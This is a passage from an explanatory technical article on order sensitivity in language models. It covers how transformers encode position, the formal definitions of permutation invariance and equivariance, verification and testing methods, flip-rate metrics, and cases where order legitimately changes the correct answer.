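# Sensitivity of language models to input order, and permutation-invariant designs

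## What does it mean for a language model's answer to depend on order?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by assigning a probability to each word that could come next (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Text is a sequence, but many of the things people put into it are sets, whose members have no inherent order, such as the options of a multiple-choice question or several documents relevant to the same query. A person or program has to list the members in some order before the model can process them. A segment is one member of such a set, and order sensitivity is any change in the model's output that comes from listing the same segments in a different order.

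Sets of this kind appear in most uses of language models. Exam-style benchmarks list answer options. When a language model judges between two answers, one has to come first. Prompts often include worked examples of the task. Search-assisted systems put retrieved documents before the user's question. Puzzles and proofs have premises that could be listed in any order, and *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested 16 models on problems, presenting each problem with its rules in 50 different orders. A model that ranks search results or products also receives them in some initial order.

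In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), language models without special training for the task gave the same prediction under three random option orders on only 55 to 57 percent of samples. A benchmark score from a single order therefore partly reflects that order, and the result of comparing two models may depend on which order the test's author happened to use. In deployment, order could also determine which applicant or product a system recommends, which gives some influence to whoever controls the list.

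### From a set to a sequence of tokens

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments such as "ing" or "pre". Phuong and Hutter (2022), who set out the whole machinery as pseudocode in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, factor the probability of a text by the chain rule:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_L\mid x_1,\dots,x_{L-1}).$$

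A language model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. To answer a question, it does this for the token that follows the prompt (the text it has received). The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. These probabilities are always conditioned on an ordered list of tokens, so the same tokens in a different order are a different input.

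Serialization is the step that turns a set into such a list. With $n$ segments there are $n!$ ways to do it, so a question with four options has 24 serializations and a prompt with ten documents has 3,628,800. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes the input as

$$X=(P,E_1,\dots,E_n,S),$$

where the prefix $P$ might be the question, the $E_i$ are the segments, and the suffix $S$ might be the word "Answer:". Only the segments trade places. The words inside each segment keep their order, because there the order carries meaning. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) illustrate the point in *Position Information in Transformers* with the sentence "the cat chases the dog", which no longer has a definite meaning as the bare collection {the, the, dog, chases, cat}.

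### One question in two orders

Jurafsky and Martin print a sample question from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions: what does "a" + "ab" give in the programming language Python? The correct answer is "aab", because the plus sign joins the two strings. Here are the four options in their original order and in a different one.

| Letter | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Error | aab |
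| B | aab | a ab |
| C | ab | Error |
| D | a ab | ab |

A model that outputs B for the original order and A for the new one is right to change its letter, because "aab" has moved from the second row to the first. A model that outputs B both times has changed its answer from "aab" to "a ab", which is a fault because nothing about the question has changed. A model that outputs C and then D has answered "ab" both times. That answer is wrong, but it does not depend on order for this pair of orders. Consistency and accuracy are separate properties, and any test for consistency has to compare answers by their content.

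*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* drops the option letters in its main experiments, which removes the need to track which letter labels which option when the order changes. The options appear as unlabeled rows, and the model has to select the content directly.

### Permutation, invariance and equivariance

A permutation $\pi$ of $n$ segments is a one-to-one map from the numbers $1,\dots,n$ to themselves. The new order in the table puts original option 2 first, then 4, 1 and 3, so $\pi(1)=2$, $\pi(2)=4$, $\pi(3)=1$ and $\pi(4)=3$.

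A function is permutation-invariant, in the definition that *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) gives, if

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=f(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)})\quad\text{for every permutation }\pi.$$

The sum and maximum of a list of numbers are permutation-invariant, meaning they stay the same when the list is reordered. *Deep Sets* (2017) explains that functions on sets need this property because a set has no particular order.

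Some functions return one output per segment, for instance a score for each option. For these, invariance is the wrong demand, since the scores ought to travel with the options. The right one is permutation equivariance,

$$f(\pi x)=\pi f(x),$$

where $\pi x$ is the list $x$ after reordering. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D the probabilities (0.05, 0.70, 0.20, 0.05) under the original order. Equivariance then requires (0.70, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20) under the new one: "aab" keeps its 0.70 and takes it along to the first row. If the model returns (0.40, 0.45, 0.05, 0.10) instead, the top letter is still B and the content is now "a ab". The two properties fit together. Software that returns the text of the highest-scoring option turns an equivariant list of scores into an invariant answer, unless two options tie and the software settles the tie by their place in the list.

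For a language model, *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) states the ideal as

$$P(y\mid q_\pi)=P(y\mid q_{\pi'})\quad\text{for any permutations }\pi,\pi',$$

where $q_\pi$ is the prompt with its segments in order $\pi$ and $y$ is the answer. In a multiple-choice test, $y$ has to stand for the content of an option. If $y$ were a letter, a model that gave B a probability of 0.70 in every order would satisfy the equation perfectly while endorsing whatever happened to stand second. The equation also asks for more than a stable answer. If the probability of "aab" slips from 0.70 to 0.55 after a reordering, "aab" still wins, but the two distributions are no longer equal.

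### How a transformer processes a sequence

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The network first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (512 numbers in the original model). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector through a residual connection. In their textbook's chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) picture the running sum as a stream that starts with the token's own vector and collects contributions from each layer. Large models have 96 or more layers. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every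 entry in the vocabulary, so the prompt's segments can affect the next token only through that vector.

Attention works with three further vectors per token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Each is the product of the token's current vector and a matrix of weights learned in training. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together give a score for how much $j$ matters to $i$, and the scores become weights:

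$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad a_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, so the output $a_i$ is a weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

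The three formulas don't depend on token positions. If someone shuffles the tokens, each token still forms the same average, and the outputs are shuffled in the same way. Dufter and colleagues prove this using a permutation matrix $\Pi$ that reorders the rows of the input $X$. The reordering cancels inside the average because $\Pi^{\top}\Pi$ is the identity, and all other steps treat the rows one by one, so the whole network $F$ satisfies $F(\Pi X)=\Pi F(X)$. They call this property invariance, but the equation is the one for equivariance. This is inadequate for language because "cat" would receive the same vector in "the cat chases the dog" as in "the dog chases the cat". Transformer language models account for order with a causal mask and, usually, a position encoding.

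#### The causal mask

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the sums in the formulas run over $j\le i$. The software implements this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The mask is needed because the network is trained to predict each next token of a text, which would be trivial if that token were available as input.

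In a simplified example, the prompt "tea milk rice ?" has four tokens, each represented by a single number instead of a vector: 12 for "tea", 0 for "milk", 6 for "rice" and 6 for the question mark. Each token gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to, and the example omits residual connections and feed-forward steps to keep the arithmetic short. Each attention layer then computes a running average.

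| | "tea milk rice ?" | "milk tea rice ?" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 12, 0, 6, 6 | 0, 12, 6, 6 |
| After layer 1 | 12, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 6, 6, 6 |
| After layer 2, last token only | 7.5 | 4.5 |

After one layer, the question mark has the value 6 in both orders, because it comes last and averages over all four inputs. The values of earlier tokens can differ. The first word can draw only on itself, so "tea" keeps its value of 12 when it comes first but falls to 6 when it follows "milk". The second layer averages over these values, so the last token, from which the network predicts what comes next, ends up at 7.5 when "tea" comes first and 4.5 when "milk" does. Without the mask, every token would have the value 6 after the first layer in either order, and the final value would also be 6.

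*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) proves in general that masked attention is not equivariant, because moving a token from behind the mask into view changes the average. The paper also measures how well the mask can replace explicit position information. In a translation model, removing position encodings from only the masked part lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 34.71 to 34.49, while removing them everywhere lowered it to 14.47. The small loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unmasked part of the model still had position encodings. In a network with only masked attention, the design of most current language models, removing them hurt more, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 24.28 to 30.92.

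#### Position encodings

An absolute position encoding assigns a vector to each position in the sequence and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. "Tea" in first position therefore enters the network as a different vector from "tea" in second position, and has different queries, keys and values. The model can learn the position vectors in training, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 did, or compute them from fixed sine and cosine functions of the position. Vaswani and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical results.

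Rotary position encoding leaves the input vectors alone and acts on the queries and keys. Li (2026) derives it in *Position Encoding in Transformers* from the two-dimensional case. Treat a query as an arrow in the plane and turn it by an angle $m\theta$ if its token stands at position $m$; turn a key at position $n$ by $n\theta$. With $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$, the dot product becomes

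$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(n\theta)\,k\big)=q\cdot R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k .$$

The score depends on the contents and on the distance $n-m$, not on the absolute positions. Suppose the query of the question mark and the key of "tea" are arrows of length one that point the same way before rotation, and let $\theta$ be 30 degrees. In "tea milk rice ?" the two tokens are three places apart, so the arrows end up at a right angle and their dot product is 0. After "tea" and "milk" swap places, the distance is two, the angle is 60 degrees and the dot product is 0.5, so "tea" gets more weight even though the words are the same. Real models split each query and key into many such pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at its own speed. Because each pair's contribution rises and falls repeatedly with distance, Li warns against assuming that attention must weaken steadily as tokens move apart.

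*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes rotary encoding as the predominant method of encoding position and lists the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families among the models that use it. Li's survey records an exception, Kimi K3, whose attention layers use neither rotary encoding nor added position vectors. The model is still sensitive to position because it has a recurrent component that supplies this information implicitly by processing the text step by step and letting older content decay.

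## How can order-independence be stated as a requirement on pairs of runs?

Suppose a model receives the Python question in its original order and answers "a ab". The answer is wrong, but this run alone is not evidence of order sensitivity, because the model might give the same wrong answer in all 24 orders. A single correct answer wouldn't show whether the model is order-sensitive either. To detect order sensitivity, a tester has to compare two runs with different orders.

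Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*, motivated by computer security. They model one execution of a system as a trace, a sequence of states, and the system as the set of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in that set. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because each trace either breaks the rule or doesn't. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so it is a set of sets of traces. Whether a trace is acceptable can then depend on which other traces the system has. A typical example is the secrecy requirement that what an ordinary user sees must not depend on the commands of users with a security clearance. Checking this requires comparing a run with another run that lacks those commands. Order-independence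 has the same form, with the order of the list in place of the secret commands.

For a language model that always gives the same output for the same prompt, a trace can be just the prompt and the answer. No trace property on these pairs can express invariance. Suppose one model answers "aab" to every ordering of the Python question, and a second answers "a ab" to every ordering. Both are invariant, so a trace property that expressed invariance would have to permit all their runs. A third model answers "aab" to the original ordering and "a ab" to all the others. This model is order-sensitive, but each of its runs is also a run of the first or second model, so the trace property would permit it too.

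However, two runs are enough to show that a model violates order-independence. A safety property is a requirement for which every violation contains a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to sets of traces, or runs. In a k-safety property, the bad thing never involves more than $k$ traces. Invariance requires all $n!$ orders of a set of $n$ items to give the same output. If the outputs are not all equal, at least two of them differ, and those two runs prove the violation regardless of what any other run outputs, so invariance is a 2-safety property.

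Requirements on averages are harder to refute. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on the mean response time over all executions. No finite set of slow responses can show that the limit is broken, because enough fast responses in other executions could still bring the mean down. The same is true of a required average accuracy over an unlimited supply of questions.

### The formulas with their quantifiers

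With all quantifiers written out, and with $S_n$ for the set of all permutations of $n$ segments, invariance and equivariance are

$$\forall x\;\forall \pi\in S_n:\; f(\pi x)=f(x),\qquad\qquad \forall x\;\forall \pi\in S_n:\; f(\pi x)=\pi f(x).$$

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives an example of each property. A network that predicts a candidate's votes from the ages of a group of people should be invariant, because the order of the list makes no difference. A network that receives each hospital worker's probability of infection and decides who should go into quarantine should be equivariant, so that reordering the workers reorders the decisions in the same way.

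The first quantifier, $\forall x$, covers every list the model could receive. A benchmark with a thousand questions checks only a thousand values of $x$, so passing it doesn't show that the requirement holds for other lists.

Numerical outputs rarely match to the last digit, so a practical requirement needs a tolerance. Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, use the form

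$$B_1\le x\le B_2\;\Rightarrow\;\big|\sigma_{\text{out}}(f(x))-f(\sigma_{\text{in}}(x))\big|\le M,$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ bound the inputs, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ reorders the input, $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ reorders the output and $M$ is the tolerance. If $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ leaves everything in place, the formula expresses invariance. If it is the same reordering as $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, the formula expresses equivariance. The formula also names one particular permutation instead of demanding all of them. This is useful for a network that looks at four bridge hands and predicts which team can make a game contract: exchanging the hands of two partners should leave the prediction alone, but giving North's hand to East may change it. Which permutations belong in the requirement depends on the task.

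### From adjacent swaps to all orders

The second quantifier covers $n!$ permutations, but a proof only has to deal with $n-1$ of them. An adjacent swap exchanges the segments in two neighboring places and leaves the others alone. Since repeated adjacent swaps can sort any list, every permutation is a chain of them. The new order of the Python question takes three:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
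| Original order | Error | aab | ab | a ab |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | aab | Error | ab | a ab |
| Swap places 3 and 4 | aab | Error | a ab | ab |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | aab | a ab | Error | ab |

If no adjacent swap changes the output for any input, consecutive rows have the same output, so the first and last rows do too. The same reasoning applies to every chain, which proves full invariance.

The words "at any input" are essential, because the second swap acts on a list that the first has already rearranged. Suppose a model gives the same answer for every order of segments 1, 2 and 3 except 3, 2, 1. The two adjacent swaps from 1, 2, 3 give 2, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 2, and neither changes the answer. A tester who tried only these two would miss the fault, which appears only at the third swap of a chain, such as the swap from 2, 3, 1 to 3, 2, 1. A tester who can only run the model and wants certainty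 about one particular set must therefore still try all $n!$ orders. The argument does help in a proof that treats $x$ as a variable, which for ten documents has to cover 9 swaps instead of 3,628,799 reorderings.

The chain also gives a bound for models that are only roughly invariant. Suppose every adjacent swap, at every input, moves the output by at most $e$, as measured by some distance $d$. An efficient sort exchanges each pair of segments at most once, so no chain needs more than $n(n-1)/2$ swaps. Adding up the steps with the triangle inequality gives

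$$d\big(f(x),f(\pi x)\big)\;\le\; e\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Only a complete reversal of the list needs the maximum number of swaps, because it changes the relative order of every pair.

Suppose that no adjacent swap changes the probability of any option, identified by its content, by more than 0.01. Any reordering of four options takes at most six adjacent swaps, so no probability can move by more than 0.06. An option that leads by more than 0.12 in one order therefore leads in every order. With ten documents, the same limit per swap allows a shift of 0.45. With fifteen, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the probability, so small effects from single swaps don't rule out large effects from reordering a long list.

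### Turning two runs into one

Most verification tools for neural networks analyze one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a $k$-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side, a construction called self-composition.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) applies it to neural networks by duplicating every neuron and connection. The resulting product network maps a pair of inputs $(x,x')$ to the pair of outputs $(f(x),f(x'))$. The paper studies robustness and fairness. To check order-independence instead, one would add the constraint $x'=\pi x$ and have a solver search for an input at which the two outputs differ. A complete solver either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists.

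Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, describe a general format for such queries. A hyperproperty in their sense consists of a set of permitted input tuples and a set of permitted combinations of inputs and outputs. They express both sets through small auxiliary networks, which they construct by hand. One network generates the inputs to compare, and the other computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the outputs satisfy the requirement. Their examples include monotonicity, robustness and fairness, but order fits the format easily. The first auxiliary network would turn $x$ into the pair $(x, sx)$, where $s$ is an adjacent swap, which only takes some rewiring. For invariance, the second would compute

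$$e-\max_j|y_j-y'_j|$$

from the two output vectors $y$ and $y'$. Joined to two copies of the model, these parts form one large network with a single output, and an existing verifier can try to prove that this output never falls below zero. With $e=0$, one such query for each of the $n-1$ adjacent swaps would establish exact invariance, provided that all segments have the same range of allowed values, so that a swap never leads outside the inputs under study.

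Robustness, the more common subject of this research, requires nearby inputs to receive the same class. No useful classifier can do this for all inputs, because a series of small steps connects any two inputs, so every input would have to receive the same class. Athavale and colleagues therefore consider only pairs in which the network classifies at least one input with high confidence. Order-independence needs no such restriction, because swaps connect only the $n!$ orders of the same set, so an exactly invariant model can still give different answers to different sets.

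### Proofs for small networks

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues developed a verification method specifically for permutations. It applies to networks of ReLU neurons, which compute $\max(0,z)$. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so $N$ neurons have up to $2^N$ on-off patterns, and two copies of the network have up to $2^{2N}$. A solver may have to check a large fraction of these patterns.

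Their method follows the original and the permuted input through the layers together. Going forward, it computes a region at each layer that is guaranteed to contain every pair of values that can occur there. Going backward from the output, it computes a region in which every pair is guaranteed to satisfy the requirement. If the first region lies inside the second at any layer, the requirement holds. Otherwise, the method searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, the result is inconclusive. To avoid checking every on-off pattern of the neurons, it groups neurons whose inputs always have the same sign into "tie classes". The more symmetric a network is under the permutation, the larger these groups tend to be and the fewer cases remain to check.

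The test networks had 21 to 280 neurons and had to mark the largest of $n$ numbers, with $n$ from 3 to 10. For eight networks with weights set by hand, the method proved the property in at most 2.3 seconds each. Marabou, a general-purpose solver working on two copies of the network, took 4.8 seconds for the smallest and timed out on the other seven. Both tools checked a single permutation, which moves every number along by one place. Repeating it produces only the $n$ rotations of the list, so the proofs do not establish equivariance under all permutations.

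Trained networks did much worse. The new method found a counterexample in 37 of 40 combinations of network size and tolerance, and reached no conclusion in the other three. Marabou proved the property in two of those three, both for a network of 21 neurons with tolerances of 0.7 and 0.9, which are very loose for outputs that should be 0 or 1. In two of the 40 cases, a solver found a counterexample even though the property had held on every test input. A perfect test score therefore doesn't prove equivariance, even for networks with a few dozen neurons.

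Several obstacles make these results hard to extend to language models. The worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and large language models have billions of weights. Marabou also requires functions made of straight pieces, which excludes softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Athavale and colleagues replaced the softmax at the end of their networks with an approximation built from a curve of 35 straight segments. Their networks had at most 50 neurons, and one fairness proof took 171 minutes. A transformer applies softmax in every attention head of every layer. It also multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, so the scores are not linear even before the softmax.

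According to Bollig, an algorithm can in principle decide invariance for any feed-forward network with ReLU neurons, but general results of this kind for transformers "have yet to be explored". For prompts of a fixed length, a program could try every input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. A guarantee for a large model is more likely to come from its design. For example, Dufter and colleagues prove in a few lines of algebra that unmasked attention without position encodings is equivariant for any weights and any number of neurons.

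### Testing without an answer key

When a property can't be proved, testers can still search for violations. Metamorphic testing is suited to cases where nobody knows the correct output for a given input. The tester changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the system's outputs show that effect. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nomos, a language for writing such tests. A Nomos specification has a condition on the inputs, code that runs the model $k$ times, and a condition on the outputs. Software translates it into a program that generates inputs, runs the model and records violations until the testing budget runs out. In one example, a model that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes must not assign a lower risk when the number of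 felonies goes up. Across eight models, the tests found violations of 33 of the 52 properties.

An order test takes the same form with $k=2$. The inputs are a question and a permutation of its options. The code runs the model on both versions and translates each answer letter into the text of its option, and the output condition is that the two texts match. Since the test compares the model's answers with each other, it needs no answer key and also works on questions collected from users. It cannot certify that there are no violations, as the networks with perfect test scores illustrate.

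### Flip rate and position spread

A benchmark report has to condense many such comparisons into a few numbers. The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes in at least one of $K$ tested orders. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, define it as

$$\text{FlipRate}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,|\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}|>1\,\big],$$

where $y_{i,k}$ is the answer to item $i$ in order $k$, compared by content. The bracket equals 1 if the set of answers has more than one member and 0 otherwise.

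Testing more orders never lowers the flip rate, because another run can add a new answer to the set but can't remove one. Suppose a question with four options gets one answer in 22 of its 24 orders and another answer in the remaining two. A tester has a 16 percent chance of seeing both answers with two different orders chosen at random, a 45 percent chance with six, and certainty with all 24. Flip rates measured with different values of $K$ are therefore not comparable. Paruchuri and colleagues use six orders per item, after finding that three orders detect most but not all of the flips found with six.

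The result also depends on how answers are compared. For long free-text answers, Paruchuri and colleagues have a language model judge whether each answer matches the reference, and count a flip when the verdict changes. This avoids counting a change of wording as a flip, but it also misses a switch from one wrong answer to another.

Position spread is a measure of accuracy. The tester moves the correct segment through the positions, computes the accuracy $A_p$ over all items at each position $p$, and takes the difference between the best and the worst:

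$$\text{Spread}=\max_p A_p-\min_p A_p .$$

Each $A_p$ is an average over items, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each, and the model always picks the first option on question 1 and the second option on question 2.

| | Correct option first | Correct option second |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong |
| Question 2 | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

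The model changes its answer to both questions when the order changes, so the flip rate is 100 percent. The position spread is still zero, because accuracy can stay the same even when order affects every answer.

If both measures use the same runs, the flip rate is at least as large as the position spread. When accuracy differs between two positions by 20 percentage points, the model must answer at least 20 percent of the items correctly at one position and incorrectly at the other, and each of those items counts as a flip.

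### Sampled answers and the same-order control

Language models often sample each token according to its probability, in which case two different answers do not prove a violation. Suppose a model gives "aab" a probability of 0.7 and "a ab" a probability of 0.3 in every order. This model is invariant, but two independent samples disagree with a probability of $2\cdot0.7\cdot0.3=0.42$. Six samples contain both answers with a probability of $1-0.7^6-0.3^6\approx0.88$, so a test with six orders would report a flip on most questions of this kind.

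For such a model, the requirement has to be that the two output distributions are equal, as in the equation from *Towards Order Fairness*. If the tester can read the probabilities, they count as the output, and two runs with different probabilities are again a complete counterexample. If the tester sees only sampled answers, no finite number of runs can refute equality with certainty, so the tester has to rely on statistics.

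One way to try to get around this is to fix the random numbers, as Christakis and colleagues do when testing a program that plays a moon-landing game. They play an easier and a harder version from the same random seed, repeat this for ten seeds and compare the numbers of wins, which makes the requirement a 20-safety property. With lettered options, however, this method can produce false alarms. A simple sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the tokens in a fixed order until their probabilities add up to at least that number. Suppose an equivariant model gives the letters A to D probabilities of (0.05, 0.70, 0.20, 0.05) in the original order of the Python question and (0.70, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20) in the new one. If the random number is 0.72, the sampler selects B both times. B stands for "aab" in the first case and "a ab" in the second, so the test reports a flip although the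 model has no fault.

Paruchuri and colleagues instead measure decoder noise, meaning changes of answer between runs on exactly the same input. Their same-order control presents one order $K$ times and computes a flip rate from the repeated runs. They then subtract it from the flip rate across different orders:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}}=\text{FlipRate}_{\text{perm}}-\text{FlipRate}_{\text{same}} .$$

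Both terms need the same $K$ because noise is also more likely to appear with more runs. For the invariant model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both terms are about 0.88, so the difference is close to zero, as it should be.

The difference estimates how much instability order adds on average, but it doesn't identify which individual flips are due to order. It can be negative by chance when noise dominates. It can also understate the effect of order: if noise alone flips nearly every item, the flip rate can hardly rise further. Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control on two Gemini models at temperature 0, which is supposed to make the software always pick the most probable token. Without such a control, a model's raw flip rate may include an unknown amount of decoder noise.

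## When is it right for order to change the answer?

When reordering a prompt changes a model's answer, the change proves a fault only if the reordering had no bearing on the correct answer. A flip rate, however, counts every change of content as a fault. If a prompt contains three photographs of different animals and asks which animal the second one shows, swapping the second and third photographs changes the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer both times must be wrong at least once. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition, counting a change as order sensitivity only when the order carries no semantic information.

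### Orders that carry meaning

| What the order conveys | Example | Effect of reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Chronology | "The dose is 10 mg. The dose is 5 mg." | The current dose becomes 10 mg |
| Steps of a procedure | "Start with 5. Double it. Add 3." | Adding before doubling gives 16, not 13 |
| Revision of instructions | "Answer in French. Answer in German." | The user now wants French |
| Retrieval rank | Two pages give different opening hours, and a search engine ranks one of them first | The other page now looks more relevant |
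| Rating scale | "Poor, fair, good, excellent" | "Fair" loses the neighbors that show its rank |
| Reference to the options above | "Paris, Rome, none of the above" | In first place, "none of the above" has nothing to refer to |
| Reference to option letters | "A: iron, B: zinc, C: lead, D: both A and B" | After B and C trade contents, D means iron and lead |
| Reference to a position | "What does the second image show?" | The question is about a different image |

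In several of these examples, order matters only because nothing else conveys the same information. If each sentence about the dose had a date, a reader could find the current dose no matter how the sentences were ordered. Numbering the steps of the calculation would have the same effect.

The rules for conflicting instructions are more complicated. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by a chain of command. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the platform's rules come before the developer's instructions, which come before the user's. Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, later ones override earlier ones. The order of two conflicting requests should therefore change the result if both come from the same user, but not if one comes from the developer.

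Rating scales also need their own requirement. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. These models accept yes/no questions, choices among several options, and questions about a level on an ordered scale. The paper requires order invariance only for the choices among several options. The only reordering that works for a scale is a complete reversal, because every level keeps its neighbors.

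### Task-preserving order

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) defines the permissible reorderings using an information state $Z$, which contains everything in the prompt that is relevant to the task. A reordering is task-preserving if it leaves $Z$ unchanged, which rules out any reordering that changes the correct answer or the meaning of the task.

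Their simplest example is a series of ones and zeros from a source like a biased coin, where the model has to predict the next digit. The digits are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same digits has the same probability. Only the number of digits $t$ and the number of ones $S$ then matter, so $Z=(t,S)$. With the prior that the paper uses for reference, the correct probability of a one is

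$$P(\text{next}=1)=\frac{S+\tfrac12}{t+1}.$$

For the series 1, 1, 0, 1 this gives 3.5/5 = 0.7, and the result is the same for 0, 1, 1, 1.

The information state depends on where the data come from, which may not be clear from the tokens alone. Suppose the same four digits record whether it rained on four consecutive days, in a place where rain tends to last. The most recent day is then relevant, so $Z$ has to include it. The series 1, 1, 0, 1 ends with rain and 1, 1, 1, 0 ends without it, so a good forecast would be different for each. The definition therefore requires a tester to specify $Z$ but doesn't determine what $Z$ should contain. For questions about retrieved evidence, Chlon and colleagues accordingly require a statement of which retrieval orders are admissible.

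### The semantic-first control

The same sensitivity to position can be a fault in one task and necessary in another. Chlon and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. They kept the weights and tokens fixed and changed only the position numbers used in the model's position encoding. One task was prediction from exchangeable examples. In the other, the "semantic-first" control, the first example had a special meaning, so the model needed to know which example came first. Each task had 64 items of 16 examples each, and the model saw each item in 16 orders.

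The researchers compared normal numbering with two alternatives. One restarted the numbers in each example, which preserved token order within the example but removed each example's place in the list. The other gave each example a random offset. The table shows the average log loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and how much the predictions varied across orders.

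| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable examples | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| | Restarted in each example | 0.0002 | 0.636 |
| | Random offsets | 0.0053 | 0.683 |
| First example is special | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| | Restarted in each example | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| | Random offsets | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

With exchangeable examples, restarting the numbers reduced the variance by a factor of about 21 and hardly affected the loss. Some variance remained, as expected, because the causal mask still distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones. In the semantic-first task, the same change raised the loss by 0.54. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct answer fell from 88 to 52 percent.

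General damage from unfamiliar position numbers is unlikely to explain the main result. Such numbers might hurt a model's predictions whether or not order matters, and the random offsets did raise the loss in both tasks, but restarting the numbers raised it about 27 times as much in the semantic-first task as in the other. Restarting also raised the loss less than random offsets did in the first task and more in the second. The experiment covers only one model and two artificial tasks, but it shows that removing position information can hurt predictions.

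### Questions that refer to an image's position

Paruchuri and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled the images in two benchmarks for their 2026 audit. They excluded every item whose question or answer options explicitly mention an image's position. This position-reference screen removed 52 of the 70 items they had taken from Mantis-Eval, a test of reasoning over several images, and 5 of the 200 from the medical benchmark MedFrameQA.

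Without the screen, the audit would have counted many correct answers as faults. For example, a question might ask about the second of three images, with a different correct answer for each image. The six orders put each image in second place twice. A perfect model changes its answer to match, so the item counts as a flip, while a model that ignores the images and always answers "a dog" has a flip rate of zero. If the answer key still refers to the original order, the perfect model also gets credit in only two of the six orders.

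If all the excluded items worked like this, a perfect model would have a flip rate of 74 percent on Mantis-Eval and 2.5 percent on MedFrameQA. The average, weighting the two benchmarks equally, would be 38 percent, higher than the 24 percent that the audit's 18 models averaged on the screened items.

Some of the audit's analyses predate the screen and illustrate the danger. On image sets, mostly from Mantis-Eval, voting over repeated runs in the original order scored about 40 points higher than voting over different orders. For answer options, the gap was only 5 to 11 points. A large gap would be expected if shuffling had invalidated the answer key, and Paruchuri and colleagues do not treat the image result as a clean estimate. They also label as exploratory an analysis of why answers about images flip, because they drew its 49 items before the screen.

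The screen detects only explicit references to images. The audit also shuffled search-ranked documents and the text and pictures of recipes, and the paper describes no similar screen for these. If a recipe's components are unnumbered steps, shuffling them removes information the answer may need. Some flips on these items could therefore be reasonable responses to a changed task.

### Invariance under only some permutations

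Many inputs fall between a pure set and a fixed sequence. The requirement for them has the same form as full invariance, but with a smaller collection $G$ of permutations in place of all $n!$:

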